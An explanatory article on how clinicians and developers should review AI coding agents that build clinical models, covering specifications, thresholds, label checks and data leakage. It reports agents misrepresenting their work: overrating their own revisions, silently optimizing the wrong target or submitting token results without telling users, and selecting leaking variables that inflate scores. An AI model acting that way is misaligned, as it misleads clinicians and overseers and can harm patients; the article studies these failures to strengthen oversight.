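# Human review and the division of responsibility when AI agents build clinical models

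## How AI agents build clinical models

A clinical model is a trained computer model that turns patient data, such as images, records or notes, into a diagnosis, a risk or a measurement. Until recently, a hospital needed a team of programmers to build one. Coding agents can now do much of that work. These are language models that write and run code, read the results and decide their next step with little human input. Human review here means that people inspect the agent's task, data, code and finished model before anyone accepts the model for use.

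In the older arrangement, a clinician and a developer share the work. The clinician states the problem, explains how the model will fit into practice and supplies medical knowledge. The developer, who has machine-learning, statistical or software expertise, prepares the data, chooses the type of model, writes the training code and measures the result. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with this arrangement: the two sides talk through many rounds, neither fully understands the other's field, and the finished model may score well on average but fail in the cases that worry clinicians most. The paper proposes replacing the developer with a coding agent. This removes the slow translation between clinician and developer, but it also removes a person who read the code and could object to it, so somebody else has to take over that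 review.

### The Aachen prototype, step by step

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at University Hospital Aachen, built a prototype in which a clinician types a request in plain language and gets back a trained model. One of their requests is for help telling melanoma from a harmless mole, with a plea not to miss a case.

The agent starts in a consultation mode, in which it may discuss the clinical question, look through the dataset without altering it, and point out problems such as too few patients. Its instructions forbid it to write code or start training until the user sends a fixed start sentence, word for word.

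It then turns the request into the prototype's specification, a short structured file that the agent works from. The file lists the type of task, the clinical objective, the risk preference ("prioritize sensitivity", for example), the kind of input, the form of the output and the measures to report. One of those measures becomes the primary metric, the single score the agent uses to decide whether to keep a change.

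Six clinicians tried the system through a web page that showed them the proposed setup and let them approve it or ask for revisions. Once a clinician approved the setup, the agent trained the model on remote machines, with no further human check required. The clinician could log off and wait for an email.

After approval the agent writes a first version that runs, with one file for handling the data and another for the model, its training and its evaluation. The score of this first version is the baseline. Then the loop begins:

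```
task ← agent's structured version of the request
       [PERSON: approves or revises; no training before this]
code ← agent's first runnable version
best ← primary metric of code on the validation set
repeat until 30 runs are complete:
    new   ← code with one proposed change
    score ← primary metric of new, after training
    write score to the log
    if score > best:  keep new;  best ← score
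    else:             discard new
       [PERSON: may interrupt; the agent does not wait]
run the best version once on the test set; write the manual
       [PERSON: receives the finished package]
```

Each run has a fixed time budget, 30 minutes in the current version of the paper and 40 in the first, so a full cycle takes fifteen hours or more. The instructions tell the agent not to pause to ask whether to continue, since the human may be asleep. In the paper's methods section, as in the pseudocode above, the agent keeps a change only if it improves the score, but the printed instructions also let it keep a change that simplifies the code and leaves the score equal. Two versions with equal scores can make errors on different patients, so a reviewer would want to know which rule applied.

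A wrist-fracture task in the first version of the paper shows most clearly how much the agent decides inside this loop. Only 425 training images had boxes drawn around the fractures; the other 7,637 were labelled only as having a fracture or not. The agent discovered this by inspecting the data, without being told. It trained a first model on the boxed images, used that model to draw boxes on the rest, and then trained on 6,192 images with machine-made labels. The share of fractures found rose from 51% to 72%, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 96% to 94%. All of the gains came within the first 17 runs. The technique was sensible and established, but the procedure didn't require a person to look at any of the labels on those 6,192 images.

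Finally, the agent picks the kept run with the best validation score and tests it once. It writes a prediction for every test case and a plain-language manual that explains how to run the model, how it performed and which uses it has not been validated for. If the test result is poor, the agent is instructed to report it as it stands and not to tune the model further.

The first version of the paper covers five tasks, and the current version covers eleven. Gains over the baseline can be large. For telling melanoma from moles, the AUROC (explained below) rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The baseline is the agent's own first attempt, so the comparison measures how much the loop adds. It doesn't show how well a competent developer would have done with the same images.

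### Data splits and accuracy measures

This procedure depends on keeping three sets of data separate. The model learns from the training set. The agent can compare versions of the model on the validation set any number of times. The test set is withheld until development has ended and is then used only once.

The third set is needed because repeated comparison makes scores on the second less reliable. An agent that tries thirty versions and keeps the one with the highest score will sometimes keep one that was merely lucky on those particular patients. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (Moris and Orlando, 2026), in which an agent built models for public imaging competitions, reports results consistent with this. The cell nucleus detector scored 0.717 on validation data and 0.624 on the organisers' hidden test set, and the skin-lesion classifier's score fell from 0.528 to 0.490. Luck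 may not explain the whole drop. Neither dataset identified its patients, so Moris and Orlando had to split the data by image, and images of one patient may have ended up in both the training and validation sets. The Aachen instructions require a split by patient wherever the data allow it.

The method of keeping the agent away from the test set also matters. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent never saw the test set during development, but their printed instructions have the agent run the final test itself. It can therefore reach the files by that point, and the prohibition on using them earlier is a written rule. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 15 clinical prediction tasks for agents, uses a stronger safeguard. The test outcomes never enter the agent's environment, and the researchers score its predictions elsewhere.

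As for the scores, suppose a model reads 1,000 chest radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 80 | 90 |
| Model raises no alert | 20 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

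All of these depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, and unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 7%.

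For segmentation, where the model outlines an organ or a tumour, the usual score is Dice, which is twice the area where the model's outline and the expert's overlap, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. It ranges from 0 to 1.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model can rank patients well and still predict a 60% risk for a group of patients of whom 20% fall ill. This matters with agents because the loop keeps any change that raises the primary metric, regardless of its effect on other measures. One of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested follows the same rule as the Aachen loop, making one change at a time and keeping it if the score improves. On average it beat simple baseline models on the primary score (0.518 against 0.487 on a common scale), but its calibration error was nearly three times theirs.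 Agents could produce better-calibrated risks when told to. When the researchers added calibration to the stated goal of one diabetes task, the average calibration error across four agents fell from 0.172 to 0.016, while the AUROC stayed about the same.

### How capable the agents are

In December 2025, eleven months before the newest of these systems appeared, *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested three agent systems on 20 tasks from medical imaging competitions, with 24 hours and a powerful graphics processor for each task. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, and the systems' mean percentiles lay between 4.5 and 12. These percentiles compare the agents with at most the ten best human entries in each competition, so a submission in the 0th percentile ranked below all of those entries, but not necessarily below everyone who entered. The raw scores were also low. On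 outlining strokes in brain scans, the best agent reached a Dice score of 0.04, against 0.79 for people. In a side experiment on older competitions, the agents received the winners' written reports and still fell short in most of the competitions, which led Kenia and colleagues to blame the engineering as well as missing medical knowledge.

By August 2026, Moris and Orlando had reported placing sixth among 15 teams on both tracks of PUMA, a pathology competition also included in ReX-MLE, and 31st of 125 on the skin-lesion challenge. On PUMA's tissue outlines, the ReX-MLE agents had scored zero or submitted nothing valid, while Moris and Orlando's workflow scored 0.69 and the winner scored 0.78. The improvement probably didn't come from a better language model, since they used Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the ReX-MLE models. They added structure, time (two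 to seven days per model) and a researcher who reviewed the output of each stage and launched the experiments. How much each addition contributed is unknown, because they ran everything with a single random seed and built no model by hand for comparison.

Two systems from October and November 2026 come with larger claims. Shen and Unberath (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning*, present MedicalMLOmni, which searches the published literature for a suitable recipe before it trains. They report that it came first on 19 of 20 benchmarks and, in segmentation, slightly outperformed a human expert who configured each model by hand (a mean Dice of 0.910 against 0.901). To check how much of this came from reading about the benchmarks themselves, they limited the search to sources older than each benchmark. The segmentation score fell to 0.897,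 level with the strongest conventional rival on an equal tuning budget (0.898). This restricted figure seems the better guide for a hospital with its own data, for which nobody has published a recipe.

In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a task description, labelled images and an ordinary processor, with no specialist software and no human help. On nine tasks with 2D images, the best programs reached 99% of the Dice score of nnU-Net, an established segmentation framework trained on a graphics processor, and the median run reached 95%. On four tasks with 3D scans, the best reached 85 to 88%. Agents typically took about six hours to build a program that used neural networks. But both the agents' programs and nnU-Net averaged a Dice score of only about 0.60 on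 the nine 2D tasks, and both failed badly on roughly a quarter of the outlines.

Models built from records and tables show a similar pattern. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) finds agents competitive with human-built reference pipelines at predicting clinical events and cancer survival, but warns that this does not mean either problem is solved. Its imaging results vary sharply by task. Nearly all of this work uses public or retrospective data. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which mapped 557 studies of medical agents of every kind, found the same across the field.

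Agents can build clinical models, but they are weak at judging their own work, at least when they have no labelled answers left to check against. Cao and colleagues had each agent look at its program's outlines on new patients and try to improve them. The agents revised 2,107 cases and rated their revision as better in 91% of them, but it was actually better in only 50%. The same agents did much better with outside feedback, rescuing 85% of the failed outlines when the researchers told them the true Dice score after every attempt, compared with 30% without it.

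### What counts as a review point

People can supply part of that verdict if the process gives them a real opportunity. A review point is a stage at which a named person must inspect something specific and can stop or change the work. Whether a stage qualifies depends on what the person sees, who they are, what they can change, and what happens if they refuse.

The approval step in the Aachen prototype is a review point because the clinician who made the request sees the proposed setup and can revise it, and training does not start without approval. Moris and Orlando's workflow has several review points, since the researcher starts each stage by hand and can refuse by not starting the next one. MedicalMLOmni can show its plan to the user for confirmation, but this is optional, and with the option off there is no review point before training.

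The thirty runs of the Aachen loop do not qualify either. The agent logs every score, and anyone with access may read the log or interrupt, but the agent continues without requiring anyone to do so. The handover of the finished model is a harder case. The clinician sees the test results and the manual and can decline to use the model, but refusal has no consequence in the procedure. The agent closes the project by writing a status file, and it may enter "success" once the training, test run, output format, prediction file and manual are in order, even if no one has accepted the model.

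## Checking the specification before training starts

In the Aachen prototype, approving the specification is the last thing a person has to do before receiving the finished model. An error missed at this stage is hard to find later, because the agent measures its own work against the same document. The agent uses the specification to write an evaluation function, the code that scores a model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues instruct the agent not to change that function during the loop unless the user asks. Before the final test, the agent must confirm that the function has not changed since the baseline.

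These rules keep the agent from improving its scores by changing how it computes them, but they also preserve any mistake in the original specification. Suppose a hospital wants to predict kidney injury, and the specification defines it by a billing code that staff enter for only half of the patients who have it. The training, validation and test labels all follow that definition, so the model can score well on all three sets, and again at a second hospital with the same coding habits. Fitting the validation set too closely lowers the test score, but a wrong outcome definition may not lower any score. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) warns of the same problem in any workflow with many stages, where an early misreading affects every later stage.

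### What the specification must settle

| Entry | What it must settle | Example of a misreading and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | On whom staff will use the model | The agent drops a group that the clinic sees daily, and the scores don't cover it |
| Outcome | What counts as a case, and on what evidence | The model learns to predict a billing code instead of the disease |
| Prediction time | The moment at which staff will use the model | A model for use at admission learns from blood results of the third day |
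| Intended use | Who acts on the output, and how | A model for sorting a worklist ends up ruling out disease |
| Worse error | How many false alarms one missed case is worth | The agent settles the trade by itself |
| Primary metric and its direction | Which score the loop pursues, and whether higher or lower is better | The loop keeps changes that make the model less useful |

The prototype's own file covers only part of this list. It has no separate entries for the patients, the prediction time or the intended use, so the agent learns about these only if the clinician mentions them or the agent brings them up in conversation.

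The melanoma model's training and test data leave out some patients it might be used on. A standing rule in the agent's instructions lets it omit diagnoses that the clinician didn't ask about. The request concerned melanoma and moles, so the data contain only those two. In the version of the dataset with eight diagnoses, 2,369 of the 6,191 test images (38%) show something else. Some show basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. In a clinic the model would still give such a lesion a melanoma score, but the reported accuracy doesn't cover these cases. The restriction makes sense if a dermatologist has already narrowed the choice to melanoma or mole, but then someone should write that condition into the specification.

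This kind of mistake can be harder to spot with hospital records. *EHR-Complex* (2026), a benchmark of questions about such records, includes one about patients who had a certain bowel diagnosis and a kidney test during their first admission and a microbiology test during their second. The agent answered 771, which was too many, because it made an assumption about each patient's timeline that changed which admission counted as the next one. A one-line description of the patients would not have exposed this error, so the entry also needs the counting rule. Ideally, it would also include the clinician's rough estimate of the number of patients, so that software can warn when the agent's count is far off.

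Outcomes that sound simple need a rule too. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical experts wrote instructions for a language model that extracts facts from patient records. One expected cancer stage to be easy, but it required clinical nuance. Another pointed out that evidence of a recurrence may come from a biopsy, a scan or a clinician's note. A model that learns about recurrence only from biopsies will predict it in a narrower group of patients than one that learns from all three.

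Under the Aachen instructions, the agent infers the model's intended use from the type of task, treating classification as decision-making and detection or segmentation as assistance. I don't think a hospital should rely on that rule, because segmentation can also inform treatment decisions. For example, one clinician wanted outlines of the femoral head (the ball of the hip joint) to take measurements from children's radiographs, and a treatment decision could depend on those measurements.

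Agents have also confused the type of task. *FedAgentBench* (2025) tested an older generation of agents on medical imaging workflows, and some recommended ultrasound datasets for a task on tissue slides. When unsure, the agents tended to give plausible but wrong reasoning instead of expressing doubt.

The direction of the metric is the easiest entry to check with software. If someone enters "higher" as better for a measure of error, the loop will keep changes that make the model worse. A developer can catch this by scoring two sets of made-up predictions, one perfect and one shuffled, and confirming that the loop ranks the perfect set as better.

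### From "not a single case" to an operating threshold

The request for the melanoma model ended with "Please try your best to not miss a single case." Only a model that flags every lesion can guarantee that, and such a model is useless. The agent therefore has to interpret the request as a tradeoff between missed melanomas and false alarms. Zhao and colleagues took the request to mean that sensitivity should come first, and they lead with sensitivity at 80% specificity. This is the share of melanomas the model flags when its threshold is set to clear 80% of harmless moles. It rose from 0.602 for the agent's first version of the model to 0.909 for the final one.

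At that threshold, the final model still misses about 9 of every 100 melanomas, down from 40 in the first version. This is a large improvement, but it does not literally meet the request, and nothing in the clinician's sentence points to 80%. Before approving that figure, a clinician should see it as numbers of patients. If 1,000 suspicious lesions include 50 melanomas, the final model would find about 45, miss 5, and raise 190 false alarms.

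Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed melanoma and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose the model gives a lesion a calibrated risk p of being melanoma. An alert does harm only if the lesion is a mole, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent does harm only if the lesion is a melanoma, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The alert is the better choice when

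```
p × C_FN  >  (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p  >  t,   where   t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)
```

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is t = 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05, and the model should raise an alert at any risk above 5%. Among 100 lesions with a risk of exactly 5%, 95 are moles and 5 are melanomas. Alerting on all of them causes 95 units of harm and alerting on none causes 5 × 19 = 95 units, so the two choices are equally harmful. Taken literally, "not a single case" makes C_FN infinite and t zero, so the model would raise an alert for everyone.

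A clinician can supply the ratio without any mathematics by saying how many harmless moles they would remove to avoid missing one melanoma. That number limits how far to raise sensitivity. In the example above, lowering specificity from 80% to 60% would add 190 false alarms and find at most the 5 melanomas still missed, which is at least 38 more false alarms for each additional melanoma found. A clinician who answered 19 would reject that change, though a smaller reduction in specificity might be worthwhile. Net benefit, a measure used later to judge the finished model, uses the same ratio.

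The formula works only if the model's scores are real probabilities. For a different task, the Aachen agent built a detector of chest drains and set its threshold to 0.05 to miss as few as possible. Under the formula, that threshold corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. But the agent had trained the detector with focal loss, which gives difficult cases more weight and can distort the scores as probabilities. A score of 0.05 from such a model may not mean a 5% risk, so the developer has to check calibration before inferring that ratio from the threshold.

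When a request is worded more loosely, the agent decides more of the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Another request was for a model to help diagnose skin lesions, with priority for melanoma. In the first version of the paper, the loop raised specificity for melanoma from 81% to 91% and sensitivity from 68% to 74%. The model improved more at avoiding false alarms than at detecting melanomas, and it still missed about a quarter of them. A clinician who wanted to find more melanomas could have asked for a lower threshold and accepted losing some of the gain in specificity.

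### Corrections and changes of design

The agent sometimes improves the clinician's request. One clinician asked for outlines of the heart's chambers on chest radiographs. The agent explained that the boundaries between chambers are barely visible on them and recommended evaluating the model mainly on the outline of the whole heart. Another asked for the pelvic bones, but the dataset had annotations only for the femoral heads, so the agent helped narrow the task to those. A clinician with little experience of AI asked for a single femoral head on a radiograph of the whole pelvis without saying which side. The agent noticed this and proposed one model that outlines both.

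These are useful corrections, but each also changes what the clinician will get. If the primary metric is measured on the whole heart, for instance, the loop no longer selects for good chamber outlines, and anyone who still wants them should know this before approving. The agent could find all three problems by looking at the images and annotations, but a wrong prediction time or a misunderstood use in the clinic may not show up in the data. Zhao and colleagues present the corrections as examples and don't report how many flawed requests the agent accepted.

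In other cases, the clinician's wishes changed the model's design. One clinician wanted a second reader that would flag suspected pneumothorax at the apex, the top of the lung, without many unnecessary alerts. The agent built a model with two operating thresholds, standard and quiet, and recommended the quiet one. The quiet threshold reduced false alerts from 2.59% to 0.71% of normal apices at the hospital in Aachen, from 1.71% to 0.67% at a hospital in Nagoya, and from 3.65% to 1.71% on the development dataset. Since a chest radiograph shows two apices, the rate per patient can be up to twice as high. The clinician also needs to know how many cases the quiet threshold misses that the standard one would catch.

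The request for femoral heads led to a new primary metric. The clinician had stressed that even slight contour errors could affect the measurements, and Dice is not very sensitive to them. If the expert draws a circle with a radius of 50 pixels and the model draws one of 52 around the same centre, the radius is 4% too large but Dice is still 0.96. The agent therefore gave equal weight to Dice and to normalized surface Dice, which measures the share of the two boundaries that agrees within a set tolerance. The tolerance also needs approval, because a loose one would hide the errors that worried the clinician.

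Some of what clinicians want can't be expressed as a metric. One clinician wanted a fracture detector in which the image regions behind the prediction would also show where the fracture is. The agent built the model around a single map that serves both purposes, and in 96.3% of the fractures evaluated, the map's highest point lay inside the area experts had marked. A high AUROC alone would not have guaranteed this property, so the specification has to list it as a separate requirement.

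### How faithfully agents translate requests

In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the agent had successfully interpreted all three plainly worded requests. In the current version, they acknowledge that nobody has systematically evaluated this step, that the conditions under which it fails are unclear, and that an agent may improve a model without fully meeting the clinician's needs. All six clinicians in the user study agreed that the agent had understood their goals. This is encouraging, but it measures their impressions, and a clinician who missed an error in the setup would also feel understood.

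The closest test, *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside medicine. It made 51 prediction tasks with a clear target ambiguous by giving the column to be predicted a neutral name and adding a second, equally plausible column. Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, built a model for the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the tasks, which is unsurprising because random guessing would do about as well. Worryingly, however, the agents told the user about the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers.

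In another 61 tasks, the researchers removed the metric from the request. Between 16% and 62% of the runs then failed silently, depending on the agent. Some agents optimized a different objective, and others submitted a token result, such as the same prediction for every case. In one task that called for a ranking by probability, an agent produced only yes-or-no answers. A clinician using a model like that could not adjust the decision threshold.

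When agents could ask one question and received a truthful answer, the share of models built for the wrong column fell sharply, to between 2 and 24%. But the agents were poor judges of when to ask. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous columns and none of the clear ones, while GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric. Under looser instructions, agents also asked needless questions about fully specified tasks, often about style.

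These rates don't carry over directly to hospitals. Real column names give hints, laboratories have since released stronger models, and a busy clinician may answer less clearly than the program that replied in the experiment. Stoisser and colleagues also did not test prediction time. A hospital would find it harder to recognize a wrong choice than the researchers did, because they had kept the original target and a hospital has no such answer key for its own request. No comparable test with clinical requests seems to exist yet.

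Training can make agents ask more often. With *CLEAT* (2026), one such training method, an agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions on general tasks, leaving about one in seven unquestioned. Automatic checks of the written specification have limited use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that language models usually produce valid statements, at rates above 90%, when they translate plain language into formal specifications. But no study kept errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Software can confirm that every entry exists and has a permitted value, but a person has to judge whether the entries match what the clinician meant.

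### Who signs, and when to reopen the review

The prototype requires only the clinician's approval. Requiring the developer's approval as well would be safer, because checking the specification takes both clinical and technical knowledge. The clinician should approve the patients, the outcome, the prediction time, the intended use and the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The developer should confirm that the primary metric reflects this preference, that the specification correctly states whether higher or lower values are better, that the dataset contains the labels needed for the outcome, and that the evaluation function computes the specified metric. A hospital that replaces its developers with an agent would still need a developer for this step.

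Both need to see which entries came from the clinician and which the agent added. The Aachen instructions require the agent to fill in clinically important metrics that the clinician left out, so an entry may look like a deliberate decision when nobody made one. Marking each entry as "stated" or "inferred" would solve this. Agents often fail to ask when they should, so the clinician should answer the same questions about all six entries in every project, whether or not the agent finds anything unclear.

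The signatures should also cover the agent's standing rules. Under one rule, the agent must not limit itself to fully labelled images when other images have weaker labels for the same condition. In the wrist-fracture task, the agent went on to train on boxes it had drawn itself. A clinician who approves the specification also accepts this kind of decision, probably without knowing it.

A change to any of the six entries should reopen the review before the next run. A new model architecture or batch size needs no signature, since it doesn't change the objective. If the primary metric changes, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones, and the agent has to rerun the baseline. A new operating threshold requires no retraining, but it changes which patients the model misses, so the clinician should sign again. The agent can also change an entry without editing the file, for example when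 it finds that labels are missing and starts creating its own. Because the Aachen instructions forbid the agent from pausing during the loop, someone would have to write an exception for such cases.

Correcting the specification is harder after the final test. If someone revises it because of a disappointing test result, they have used the test set to guide development, so the next version has to be tested on new patients.

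## Checking the patients, labels and variables in the data

The specification states which patients, outcome and prediction time the clinician wants, but a hospital's records may not match it. The cohort, meaning the patients whose records are used to develop the model, may include people who never existed. The labels may miss half of the cases, and a variable may contain information that nobody had at the prediction time. Some of these faults leave the agent's scores unchanged and others raise them, so an agent that repeatedly revises the model to raise its score will not remove them.

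### Who authorizes access to the records

Someone has to give permission before the agent sees any data. This can be before there is a specification to approve, since an agent like the Aachen one may look through the dataset during the consultation. Zhao and colleagues offered the clinicians who tried their web page five public datasets, behind an access code. A hospital that wants to use its own records needs permission from whoever controls them, and from an ethics committee where the law requires its review. For outside data, the owner sets the terms. MIMIC-IV, a large public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, is open only to people who obtain credentials and accept a data use agreement.

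A clinician's or researcher's permission to read patient records does not necessarily cover an agent. If the agent's language model runs on a company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, so the approval should name the model and where it runs. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for agents that build clinical models, used such hosted models only on invented patients and allowed only local models to read real records. Its software stops if someone pairs a hosted model with real data. This protects patients, but it also means that *LeakBench* tested the strongest agents only on invented patients.

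### Patients and labels

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps between a hospital's databases and a model. A data extraction engineer copies the records into simpler tables, and a researcher then turns those tables into a form a model can learn from. A coding agent takes over the researcher's step but has access only to what the engineer extracted, so it can't easily notice faults from the first step.

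Most hospital databases contain test patients, whom staff invented to try out new software. Some also contain admissions left over from a faulty move between two record systems, or admissions that staff opened for a bed or a piece of equipment so they could send samples to the laboratory. An engineer can remove test patients using a list of their identification numbers, but any that remain are difficult to recognize later.

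Linking records between systems can also introduce errors. A patient may have one number in intensive care and another on the ward, and if the extraction matches the wrong numbers, one person's blood results are paired with another person's outcome. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the dates of birth in both systems. The systems may also hold different information about the same patient, so the engineer's choice of system can change who is included in a cohort of emergency patients over 60. Albu and colleagues suggest using the data from the system in which staff will use the model.

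Comparing outcome rates between hospitals is another easy check. Bao and colleagues excluded two of the 14 Chinese hospitals in their data because the recorded mortality was implausibly low. If a hospital fails to record deaths, the model is trained on patients who died but are labelled as survivors. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rule in advance, and their conclusions were the same with all 14 hospitals. An agent should also fix its rules for excluding hospitals or patients before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it can raise the primary metric by dropping the patients whom the model gets wrong.

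The labels need a separate check, because a clinician who approves "sepsis" as the outcome may have a different definition in mind from the one used to label the data. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* labels patients as having sepsis if their record contains certain administrative diagnosis codes. The Sepsis-3 clinical definition instead requires a suspected infection and acute organ dysfunction. The paper covers 27 patient groups, but the available code shows how the researchers built only one of them, so a reviewer can't confirm that the others were built the same way. An agent can avoid this problem by saving the script that selects and labels each group.

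For some outcomes, software can measure how accurate the labels are. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* examines seven conditions that a blood test can establish, such as acute kidney injury and low sodium, in about 244,000 admissions to children's and adult services at two institutions. It treats the blood test result as the truth and calculates the sensitivity and specificity of the diagnosis code against it. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own records before training a model.

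Where no such test exists, a clinician has to read charts, and the choice of charts matters. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients had the condition and the code found only 20 of them. The other 20 are among the 980 patients labelled healthy, about 2% of that group. If the clinician reads 60 randomly chosen charts from the group, there is a nearly 30% chance that none shows a missed case, even though the code missed half the patients with the condition. A better sample would concentrate on patients who were probably ill, such as those who received the usual drug for the condition but have no code. Software can select these charts.

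The date attached to a label can also mislead. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pancreatic fistula, a leak after surgery on the pancreas. Its consensus definition involves a fixed day after the operation, so the recorded date may come days after the surgeons first became concerned. A model that raises an alert one day before that date seems to give early warning, but the surgeons may already have been treating the patient.

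### Whether each variable was known at the prediction time

Leakage occurs when developers use information that would be unavailable in real use or that reveals the test answers. In hospital records, this information often dates from after the prediction time. The model then does well on old records but worse on live patients, for whom those fields are still empty.

Human developers made this mistake before agents did. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 100 published prediction models that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the current admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, which hospital staff finalize only after discharge. Both databases carry explicit warnings against this use.

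Ramadan and colleagues tested how much the codes reveal by training a model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Its AUROC was 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. The codes most strongly associated with death included brain death and an encounter for palliative care. An agent that searches the literature for a method, as MedicalMLOmni does, could find one of these 37 models and copy the error.

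LeakBench tests whether agents make the same kind of mistake when they choose the variables themselves. In every task, the agent must build a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, and the available data include variables that staff would record too late to use in the prediction.

| Dataset | Size | Share who died | Prediction time | Variables that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
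| Invented hospitals | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV | 430,731 admissions, one US centre | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Chinese hospital records | 1.79 million admissions, 12 hospitals | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not marked as present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

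The suite runs six checks on the agent's work. Besides the timing of variables, they cover overlap between training and test patients, calibration, separate reporting for each hospital, patients with codes that the model has never seen, and net benefit. The timing check gives every variable a 1 if it was available at the prediction time and a 0 if it was not:

```
available(v) = 1   if the time of v is no later than the prediction time
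             = 0   otherwise

available(derived variable) = lowest value among its sources
derived variable with no declared sources: 0
```

The second rule matters because agents tend to combine variables. Suppose an agent builds a "severity score" from age, the first blood pressure and the number of procedures during the stay. For a prediction at admission, age and blood pressure each get a 1 but the number of procedures gets a 0, so the whole score gets a 0, whatever its name. In an early trial, a Claude model used a leaking variable to build new count variables. The check caught this because it treats a combination with undeclared sources as unavailable.

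In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues gave agents the invented patients and one of two instructions. The unconstrained instruction asked for the highest AUROC and left the prediction time open. The constrained one added that the model must predict at admission and use no later information. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose at least one leaking variable in all 10 unconstrained runs and in none of the 10 constrained runs. Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers tested through a chat program with only three runs per instruction, chose no leaking variables under either instruction. It left out the late variables even though it found that they raised the AUROC.

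For GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, adding the prediction time to the request eliminated the observed leakage. This is a good reason to give the prediction time its own entry in the specification. The Aachen instructions say that leakage is "strictly forbidden", but an agent can't determine whether a laboratory result came too late without information about when staff will use the model.

A written prediction time is still not a reliable safeguard. Zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. Two older models that Bao and colleagues tested in August often leaked despite the constraint, DeepSeek V3 in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10, although the full logs of those runs are unavailable. The invented task also has only seven variables, three of which leak, so it is much simpler than a hospital database.

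The problem also occurs without a language model. A simple program that adds whichever variable most improves the validation score also selected every leaking variable in ten out of ten runs, whether the score was AUROC or AUPRC. A variable that staff recorded after the prediction time is often an excellent predictor, and neither score accounts for the timing.

### Why the AUROC hides a leak

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking variables raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. The melanoma model's AUROC rose by more than twice as much over its thirty runs, so a reviewer who saw a 0.07 rise in an agent's log would probably take it for ordinary progress.

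The difference arises because few patients die. For example, among 1,000 admissions with 20 deaths, a model without the leak might flag 16 of the 20 patients who die and 98 of the 980 survivors. With the leak, it might flag the same 16 patients but only 20 survivors.

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged (sensitivity) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Survivors flagged | 98 of 980 (10%) | 20 of 980 (2%) |
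| Precision | 16 of 114 (14%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |

The leak lowers the share of survivors flagged, which affects the AUROC, by only 8 percentage points, but it triples precision, which affects the AUPRC. This makes the model look far more useful, but the AUROC reflects little of the apparent improvement.

Reporting the AUPRC as well helps, but a reviewer can't identify a leak from a high value alone, without knowing what the model would have scored without the leak. Bao and colleagues get that score by retraining the model without the suspect variables. On the Chinese records, a local agent's model had an AUPRC of 0.28 with the leaking variables and 0.14 without them. Software can run this comparison for any variable that a reviewer doubts.

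### Making and verifying the availability labels

Once every variable has an availability label, a fixed program can remove the leak without any judgement by dropping each variable labelled 0 and training the model again. When Bao and colleagues applied this procedure to ten leaking models, no leak remained. They also had a language model revise its own work in response to the problems the program found, which worked but was unnecessary for this task.

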